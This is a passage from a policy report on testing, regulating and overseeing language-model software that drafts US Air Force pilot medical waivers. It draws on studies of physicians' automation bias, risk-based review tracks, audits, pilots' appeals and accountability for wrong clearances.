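A similar trial of waivers would have to be large. If physicians working alone make wrong clearances in 2% of cases, as in the AMRAAM sample, and software cuts that to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That is two years of the ACS's entire caseload. A smaller trial would still be worth running because it could reveal delays, confusing drafts and large increases in error, but it couldn't show that the software makes clearance safer.

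Duke University's health system expanded its use of Scout, a record-search tool, in stages. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a randomised trial across seven specialties in late 2025, a limited launch, and then a release across several hospitals in July 2026. In the trial, Scout cut the time to complete tasks by 37.6%. The later study of its wide release did not retest performance or measure patients' outcomes. An air force should do both, since physicians who volunteer for a trial may use software more carefully than those who receive it in a general release.

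### Monitoring, and when to test again

Live cases alone would reveal a new fault slowly. About 19 ACS cases a month end in refusal. If an update made the software wrongly clear 5% of unfit pilots, there would be a 38% chance that it cleared none in the first month, so even a panel that reread every file would have no error to find. Running the new version on 100 stored cases of unfit pilots would take a few hours and have a 0.6% chance of missing the same fault.

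*A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Harada, 2026) proposes a fixed set of questions for testing hosted models, because a supplier can change a model without the hospital noticing. Harada put the questions to ChatGPT 5.4 on a single day in March 2026 to record a baseline of how the model normally answers. The trial shows that a hospital can set such a baseline, but because it lasted only one day, it does not show how well the method detects later changes.

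The Air Force would need to retest after any of these changes:

| Change | Why it matters | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or a compressed version of the old one | It may fail on different files | All held-back cases, then a short silent trial |
| New instructions | A few words can alter every draft | All held-back and constructed cases |
| New record or tracking system | Dates, letters or test results may move or disappear | A check against original documents, then a short silent trial |
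| New medical standard | The old answer may now be wrong | New reference answers for every affected condition |
| New base, aircraft or service | The patients and their records may differ | Separate counts for the new group |

The last two are easy to overlook because the software stays the same. According to Bedi, the Air Force has created or updated policies on six subjects in five years, including high cholesterol and eye surgery, and is studying whether pilots with artificial discs in their necks can fly high-performance aircraft. Each quarterly review of the standards should end with a list of the test cases whose correct answers have changed.

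Results can also differ between hospitals. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* tested programs that predicted which emergency patients would return and need admission. A language model did better than the strongest conventional method at Weill Cornell, but a much cheaper statistical formula did just as well as the language model at Vanderbilt. The researchers attributed the difference to how much useful information each hospital kept in written notes rather than in coded data. A waiver tool tested on one base's thorough notes might do worse at a base where clinicians mostly tick boxes.

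Record systems change too. A new version of the waiver tracking system was released in April 2026. It belongs to a group of applications with 55,740 users, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. A small change in how the system stores attachments could affect thousands of files.

Frequent updates would soon use up the new test cases. If the supplier replaced the model four times a year, each version could be tested on only about 57 new refusals, and even a test with no errors would leave an upper bound of 5% on the error rate. Testers can reuse old cases if the developers never see them, but each round reveals a little about what the test contains. The Air Force would do better to keep one version for a year or two, even though it would fall behind the newest models, and its contract would have to allow this. At the Dutch hospital, the company that supplied the record system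 chose and maintained the model, and the researchers could not replace it.

### Which rules apply in 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs that advise clinicians fall outside the legal definition of a device. The agency issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 to replace its 2022 guidance, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports, and replaced that version on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), an unofficial transcript of the later text, lists four criteria from the law. A program escapes the definition only if it meets them all:

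- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings;
- it displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or sources such as clinical guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

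Small differences in design can therefore change how the FDA treats software. Software that copies "4.3 centimetres" from the radiologist's report on the captain's aorta could meet the first criterion, but software that measures the aorta on the scan would be a device. The FDA also says it does not intend to enforce device rules on a program that predicts future heart disease from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, if the program meets the other criteria. It still oversees programs that predict a heart event in the next 24 hours.

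A recommendation on whether the captain may fly fits the third criterion poorly, because it neither diagnoses nor treats her. Fitness for duty arguably falls outside medical-device law altogether. In a partial parallel, the FDA says that software analysing a retina to control entry to a building is not a device. But waiver software also estimates the risk from a disease, which seems much more medical than controlling entry. It is unclear how the FDA would settle this, or how it would treat software that a military agency builds for its own physicians. The guidance is not legally binding.

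How physicians use the software could also affect the answer. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An ordinary waiver takes weeks, but the same program could be harder to defend if a wartime commander wanted 40 pilots cleared overnight.

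The Defense Department's requirements are less clear. Its 2020 ethical principles for AI call for testing a system's safety, security and effectiveness within defined uses throughout its life, but set no pass mark. A December 2024 department manual covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, but it may not apply to a small drafting tool that a health agency builds itself, because operational testing developed around equipment that the services buy through formal programmes. A team would need to confirm with the department whether the manual applies and whether its text has changed.

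Approval by the Defense Health Agency is equally uncertain. The agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) describes an inventory of applications, cooperation with the FDA and regular meetings with the Defense Department's AI office, but these don't amount to permission to use a particular tool. The Air Force sets its own flying standards, so the agency's approval might cover access to the captain's record but not the use of a draft to decide whether she flies. The team should get written answers from both the agency and the Air Force.

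It should do so before the silent trial. According to the orthopaedic guide, the ethics board for such a study must determine whether the software is a medical device. The AMRAAM study avoided most of this because its board decided that it was not human-subjects research. A board might decide differently about a live trial of software.

### What a published test should disclose

Two reporting guidelines from civilian medicine would make a test of waiver software much easier to judge. TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant and colleagues published in 2025, is a checklist of 19 main items for studies of language models in health care. DECIDE-AI, from Vasey and colleagues in 2022, covers small early studies in which clinicians use AI advice on real patients. Both concern what researchers report, so a bad program can comply with them fully. Applied to waivers, they would call for at least:

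- the exact model and version, its instructions, and how much text it can read at once;
- where the files came from, which ones the testers excluded, and why;
- who set the reference answers, what they saw, and how often they disagreed;
- the number of errors of each type and the number of pilots tested, by condition and aircraft;
- for live use, who used the software, how often they rejected its advice, what changed during the study, and every harm or near miss.

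The Dutch tool could take in at most 128,000 tokens (the short pieces into which a model divides text), or very roughly 95,000 words. A pilot with a long career and a complicated illness may have a longer record, and readers need to know what the software does with the text beyond that limit.

An air force can't publish every result in detail, because when a group of diseases has only five refusals, a table by condition and aircraft might identify a pilot to anyone in her squadron. The Air Force could publish pooled results and show the full table to outside reviewers who agree to keep it confidential. It should not cite privacy to withhold the total number of unfit pilots in the test, because without that number nobody can tell whether "no wrong clearances" came from five cases or 500.

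## How physicians should review the software's output

Software that passes every test will still make some mistakes, and the usual way to catch them is to have a physician read and sign each draft. This protects pilots only if physicians notice the mistakes. The number of signatures doesn't show whether they do, just as the waiver authority's 98% acceptance rate doesn't show how accurate the ACS is. Better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers knew that some of the advice was wrong. None of these experiments involved flight surgeons or waivers, so they give a rough idea of how physicians behave but can't predict how many clearances will be wrong.

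### Physicians who received wrong advice

The clearest test took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to judge the models' answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

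Physicians given error-free AI advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect physicians from flawed advice. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

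A flight surgeon who signs a waiver draft is editing a document rather than making a diagnosis. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues that is closer to this task. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four, but 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing a word. Physicians might take more care over a waiver than over a routine message.

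Physicians did better when they had already committed to an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone and then saw a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Depending on the task, physicians resisted or corrected between about a third and two-thirds of the errors.

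Physicians sometimes agree with wrong advice by coincidence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied 13 Spanish family physicians in 260 simulated consultations about difficult cases. An AI assistant improved their diagnoses overall. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance, but the 38.8% shows that physicians and software often make the same mistake independently. A physician's agreement is therefore weaker evidence that a draft is right than it seems.

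*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. It found no sign that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison did not test what physicians do when an assessment is wrong.

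### Whether experience helps

The Air Force could give the reviews to its most experienced flight surgeons. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues that tested this idea on 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

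| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. This is a concern for an air force where a new flight surgeon may qualify after preparing four waiver packages.

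Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany. Fourteen said that the decision remained with the physician, but three admitted that AI had strongly influenced them. One trainee said that to notice an error, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge". A flight surgeon who has never handled a case of widened aorta would have the same difficulty noticing errors in the software's draft about one.

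Physicians can't count on learning the software's weaknesses by using it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, told 105 physicians, with 13 years' experience on average, that an AI had sorted 60 fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a new drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the result after each decision but still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled as likely to respond well and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

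Those physicians saw 60 outcomes in one sitting, but a flight surgeon may wait years for one and may learn nothing from it. So someone has to collect outcomes across many pilots and send them to her.

### One wrong clearance in 191

Suppose 1,000 pilots apply for waivers and the waiver authority should refuse 50. The software correctly refuses 45, wrongly clears five, and clears all 950 fit pilots. Physicians then review 955 proposed clearances, of which five, or 1 in 191, are wrong.

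| Share of the wrong clearances that physicians catch | Wrong clearances left | Share of unfit pilots cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 2% |
| 40% | 3 | 6% |
| One-third, as in the study of patient messages | about 3.3 on average | 6.7% |

At the earlier loss ratio of 1,000 to 1, even the single error in the first row is a greater loss than grounding all 950 fit pilots. Good reviewers can't make up for this software's errors, so its makers would have to improve it before anyone relied on it to propose clearances.

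Catching 80% would also be hard. A flight surgeon who reviews four proposed clearances a month would see a wrong one about every four years. In between, every draft she checked would be right, so she would have good reason to trust the drafts more and read them less closely.

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer also look for rare cases. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers in North American breast screening at three or four per 1,000 women, compared with about five wrong clearances per 1,000 in this example. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during routine work,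 when cancers were rare, than in the single session.

In laboratory studies, people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one study in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, one cause is that people who seldom find anything become quicker to answer that nothing is there. Searching a picture is different from reading a medical file, so these percentages don't carry over to waivers. But a physician who has just read forty correct drafts could easily stop looking for errors sooner too.

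For this reason, the experiments on wrong advice probably overstate the share of errors that physicians would catch at an error rate of 1 in 191. Researchers put errors into half the cases that one group saw in Pakistan and into 22% of the patient messages.

Heavy mental load and time pressure can both make a physician's review less reliable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people under a heavy mental load are especially likely to skip independent checks. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists used AI advice to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it made the resulting errors larger. A hurried flight surgeon might likewise defer to wrong advice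 no more often than an unhurried one, but make a larger error when doing so, such as signing an unrestricted waiver instead of only loosening a restriction.

Completing 955 reviews takes about 318 hours at 20 minutes each, or about 80 hours at five minutes each. Before an air force counts on saving those 238 hours, it should measure how many more errors its physicians miss in the shorter reviews.

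### Four ways to arrange the review

The order of work, and what the software may do, can matter as much as who signs.

| Design | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physician judges first, software checks second | Saves little or no writing time | The physician may drop a right answer when the software objects |
| Software drafts, physician edits | Least physician time, if the drafts are good | Missing facts are hard to spot, and the draft frames the case |
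| Two physicians review independently | Twice the physician time | Both may miss the same thing |
| Software may flag or defer, but never clear | False alarms, and no faster clearances | Physicians may relax over files without a flag |

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people who decided before seeing an AI's recommendation were less likely to over-rely on it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups scored higher than physicians using conventional resources, who scored 75%. The group that saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

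That result seems to favour showing the recommendation at once, but the trial was not designed to test cases where the software is wrong, which is when order matters most. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so deferring to it usually helped. Physicians who gave their own answers first took about a minute longer per case, on average, which is little time for a safeguard in a waiver decision. Years of experience made no significant difference to the scores.

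The physician's diagnoses also influenced the AI's. In a sample of cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Software meant to check a flight surgeon's work should therefore record its own findings before it receives the surgeon's.

Software used only as a checker can find what a physician forgot. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes a check of 800 consecutive hospital reports that found 117 real errors, most commonly omissions. Only 56.5% of the software's alerts were correct, but the review was still faster than proofreading by people alone, and a physician can often dismiss a false alert in seconds.

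One way to review the software's output is for a physician to edit its draft. *For the record* reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions are particularly hard to catch this way. In a simulation, clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit a note, and a waiver file is far longer.

The time saved is also uncertain. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians at New York University saved about 20 seconds a message. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that Dartmouth researchers who studied 146,000 messages found that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save. If the same were true of waiver drafts, this design would lose its main advantage.

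If two physicians review each case, each catches 40% of the errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss 36% (0.6 × 0.6). On average, that leaves 1.8 of the five wrong clearances, instead of three with one physician. The second review adds nothing if both physicians miss the same errors. If two of the five errors come from facts that nobody put in the record, physicians who read only the record will miss both, however many of them review it.

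Reviewers also need to work separately. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to make people better at finding rare targets, and having two people search together did not help. At 20 minutes per file, a second review of all 955 files would take flight surgeons, who are already in short supply, another 318 hours. A second review makes sense only for the cases in which a mistake would be most serious.

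In a flag-or-defer system, a physician decides every case as she does now, and the software can only point out a problem or send the file to a specialist. If the software misses something, the pilot may be worse off than without it, even though the physician still makes the decision, because people who use automated aids tend to miss problems that the aid did not flag. A flight surgeon who has learned that dangerous files carry a warning will probably read the others less carefully.

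For most waivers, the Air Force should combine the first and last designs. The software would gather the documents and list any gaps. The flight surgeon would then examine the pilot and record a provisional recommendation before the software raised any objections. The software could still write the routine history, which accounts for much of the typing. This process would lose some of the speed that made MEDAL attractive, but delaying a fit pilot by a day is much less serious than clearing an unfit one to fly a fighter.

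### Dividing cases by risk

Physicians can't spend an hour on every file, so they need a rule for choosing which ones get that much time. The FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, adopted such a rule in July 2026 for some pilots with mental health conditions. Its *AASI for Anxiety, Depression, and Related Conditions PATH* (2026) does not mention AI, but it is a good model for limiting what a reviewer may approve alone.

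An FAA physician makes the first decision. After that, the pilot's own aviation medical examiner, a doctor whom the agency authorises to issue certificates, may renew the certificate if the pilot brings:

- the FAA's authorisation, which must name this pathway;
- notes from a visit to a primary doctor at least once a year, and from the treating clinician at least every six months, the latest no more than 90 days old;
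- a status summary that both the treating physician and the examiner have completed.

The examiner must refer the case to the FAA if the pilot has a new psychiatric symptom or diagnosis, a new history of substance use disorder, or symptoms that persist despite changes in treatment. A new "yes" to certain questions on the status summary also requires referral, as does a concern from the examiner or anyone treating the pilot, even if every document is in order. The examiner must write down which item caused the referral.

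Pilots taking antidepressants previously needed recurring oversight from specially trained examiners and periodic psychiatric evaluations, according to Wingman Med's *FAA AASI PATH for Pilots Taking Antidepressants*. Pilots with simpler histories already had a less demanding route. According to FLYING's *FAA Amends Mental Health Evaluation Criteria for Pilots*, an examiner can directly certify a pilot who has had no more than two uncomplicated diagnoses, has been off medication for two years and passes a questionnaire.

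Passing work to examiners costs money. *House Report 119-242*, from the U.S. House of Representatives, describes a bill that would set aside $13.74 million a year from 2026 to 2028 to recruit and train them. AVweb reports that the FAA had approved only the first cases under the pathway by early August, so it is too new to judge by results. It also has a gap, because a pilot who hides a symptom from his examiner may hide it from his psychiatrist too and so appear to meet every condition.

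The Air Force could divide its waivers in a similar way.

| Track | Cases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: software assembles the file, a flight surgeon checks fixed conditions | Renewal for a stable problem such as mild hearing loss or a well-treated underactive thyroid, with the same aircraft, current tests, and no new symptom, medicine or diagnosis | Change is usually slow, a standard test reveals it, and sudden incapacitation is unlikely |
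| Examination in person | First waiver after an injury to the head, neck, back or a limb; any new symptom; a move to a more demanding aircraft; records that conflict | The deciding fact may not be in the record |
| Specialist | Heart and aortic disease, seizures, possible bleeding in the brain, a first waiver for a psychiatric illness, rare conditions, and several conditions at once | An event could be sudden or a change in judgment hard to see, and there may be too few similar pilots to test the software on |

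The captain belongs on the last track even when she renews. A fast-track rule might refer her only if her aorta had grown more than two millimetres since the previous scan. If it grew one millimetre a year, she would pass every renewal, even though her aorta would widen by a centimetre in ten years. A cardiologist who compares the newest images with the oldest would see the growth.

Fast-tracking some proposed clearances can give physicians more time for the rest without adding to their total hours. Suppose 600 of the 955 proposed clearances qualify for the fast track, and one of the five wrong ones is among them. If physicians spend five minutes on each of those 600 and 45 minutes on each of the other 355, the total is about 316 hours, almost the same as spending 20 minutes on every file. Each of the 355 slower cases gets more than twice as much time, and about one in 89 of them is wrong,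 compared with one in 191 of all the proposed clearances.

This process depends on assigning each pilot to the right review track. A written rule should determine the track, not the software's confidence score. The software may move a file to a stricter track but never to an easier one. Any physician who feels uneasy about a file should also be able to move it to a stricter track without having to prove that something is wrong.

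### What the reviewer must see

A draft should link each medical fact to the passage it came from, since the flight surgeon can't check it otherwise. But links can also mislead her. In cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found that physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no cited source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small. The researchers also did not assign the supporting citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

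A draft that reads "surgery, 12 March" could link to a genuine surgeon's letter that gives that date for a planned operation. A reviewer who saw only the highlighted date would wrongly take it as confirmation that the operation took place that day. The display should show the full sentence with the letter's author and date, alongside the operation report or a warning that there is none.

According to the research in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out, but can otherwise increase it. A link to a scan report makes a measurement easy to check. Three fluent paragraphs on why the captain is fit for fighters are about as hard to check as the question itself, so they may persuade the surgeon more than they inform her. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a clearer display of an AI system's work helped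 people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. The Air Force should judge a display by the errors physicians catch with it, not by whether they like it.

The draft should begin with a list of tests that the waiver guide requires but the file lacks, referrals without a report, and documents that the software couldn't open.

The reviewer also needs to know which rules the software applied. The FAA's *Guide for Aviation Medical Examiners* (2026) changes on the last Wednesday of each month, and the July revision added seven tables on hormonal and related conditions. A draft that cites only "the guide" could be based on an edition several months out of date. The software should cite each standard by paragraph and date, and warn the reviewer if a newer version exists.

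A confidence signal may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians with AI training and ChatGPT-5.1, in which three of six cases again contained deliberate errors. One group saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on the ratings of three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the trial can't show which of the two cues raised the scores. A green light would be risky for waivers because all three models may overlook the same missing letter. Showing only amber and red would keep much of the benefit without leading physicians to think they can stop reading.

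### Planted errors and audits

The Air Force can measure how many errors its physicians catch by adding invented files with known mistakes to the real ones. A tester reveals each invented file as soon as the physician signs or rejects it, before it can reach the waiver authority. Many of the planted mistakes should be omissions, because a test with only false statements would overstate how many errors reviewers catch.

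Planting errors is less useful as a way to keep people alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two readers for each scan. Of the seven remedies for missing rare targets, only giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also led to more false alarms. A short practice session before a day of reviews might have the same effect on flight surgeons, and the false alarms would make some fit pilots wait longer.

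Scores for individual physicians would be unreliable, and ranking flight surgeons by them would mostly reflect luck. If a flight surgeon catches eight of ten planted errors, her true rate could be from 44% to 97%. Catching 80 of 100 would narrow the range to 71% to 87%. But if testers plant one error in every 100 files to keep errors rare, planting 100 errors would require 10,000 files, more than four times the ACS's yearly caseload. Testers could realistically measure a pooled rate for each design or track, which would show whether the arrangement works.

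Auditors have to reread real clearances to find the kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant as a test. Wrongful clearances are less likely to come to light than wrongful refusals, because a cleared pilot has no reason to complain. The auditors should read each pilot's file before they see the software's draft, and they need the authority to ground a pilot immediately.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) offers indirect support for auditing files that software has passed. It simulates checks on payments in the main US food-aid programme. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect and people reviewed only the flagged cases, 17 states or other jurisdictions met their target. When people also carried out ordinary reviews of the other cases, 25 did. Even if the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases raised the number from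 17 to just 21, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error at all. These results come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions, but the same reasoning applies to fainting spells that were never recorded in a pilot's medical file.

A small random audit would still miss most wrong clearances. If three remain after review, a random tenth of the files has only a 27% chance of including at least one of them. Auditors should therefore reread every clearance in the categories where a mistake would be worst, such as heart conditions in single-seat pilots, and a random sample of the rest.

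### A pilot's right to challenge

Errors are easiest to correct if the pilot checks the draft before the file leaves the base. In a few minutes, the pilot could see that it names the wrong aircraft or describes a postponed operation as done. The pilot should receive a copy, know that software helped write it, and be able to open its sources. Because pilots want to fly, a correction that makes the pilot look healthier needs a supporting document or a physician's confirmation, but one that makes the pilot look less healthy can be entered immediately.

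If the authority refuses to clear a pilot because the software misread her record, the present appeal rules might not help her. The Air Force's 2025 memorandum required new information for an appeal, and she may have none because the correct fact was already in her file. The rules should treat a misreading as sufficient grounds for appeal. The appeal should then go to a physician who has not seen the software's draft or the first decision, and who reads the original documents before either one.

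This right to appeal takes up physicians' time, and some pilots will use it just to get a second opinion. It is still worth allowing, because a successful appeal can also reveal a fault that grounded other pilots. But appeals will expose only wrong groundings and needless restrictions. If an air force corrected its software based on appeals alone, the software would become steadily more lenient, so the air force has to weigh appeals together with the audits of approved cases.

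### Command pressure

A squadron commander can weaken a review by demanding too many files too quickly, such as 60 by Friday, even if he doesn't ask for a particular result. The medical service should therefore control each physician's workload and write her performance report, and it should never count clearances as a measure of success. If a commander asks for faster reviews, the request should be recorded with the name of the person who agreed to it.

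AVweb reports that civil pilots who apply to fly on antidepressants no longer have to supply a report from their chief pilot, although the FAA may still ask for one and still requires it in cases of substance dependence. Dropping the report has a drawback, because colleagues see things that physicians do not. Four instructors noticed the Tutor pilot's poor lookout, while the medical officer saw him in a clinic. The Air Force should keep asking commanders what they have observed, such as whether a pilot can turn to look behind him, but stop asking whether they think he is fit.

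### Who is answerable for a wrong clearance

The simplest approach is to hold the physician who signed responsible. Everyone then knows whom to ask, and she has a strong reason to read carefully. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter condition, under which responsibility has to trace back to a human who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. A flight surgeon with five minutes to review a draft without sources could not meet either part of that condition.

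People should be held responsible for what they were able to control. The flight surgeon is responsible for the examination, for asking about symptoms and for opening the sources behind the important facts. The waiver authority is responsible for the decision to let the pilot fly, which it alone can make and cannot delegate to a program. A named official in the office that runs the software is responsible for its version, its known faults and how quickly flight surgeons learn of them. Senior commanders are responsible for the loss ratio and for giving physicians enough time. The supplier may owe the Air Force money for a defect, but a contract can't make it responsible for a pilot's fitness.

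When so many people share responsibility, each may blame the others. The Air Force can limit this by listing the responsible people in writing before the software goes into use, and by recording what each one saw and did in every case.

After an accident, investigators should find out whether another competent physician would have caught the error. They can give the same file, with the same display and time limit, to ten flight surgeons who don't know the outcome. If nine spot the mistake, the physician who signed the clearance probably bears some responsibility. If nine miss it, punishing her would leave the next pilot in the same danger, and investigators should question the people who designed the review. In the study of patient messages, at least 13 of 20 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, which shows that most reviewers can miss the same mistake.
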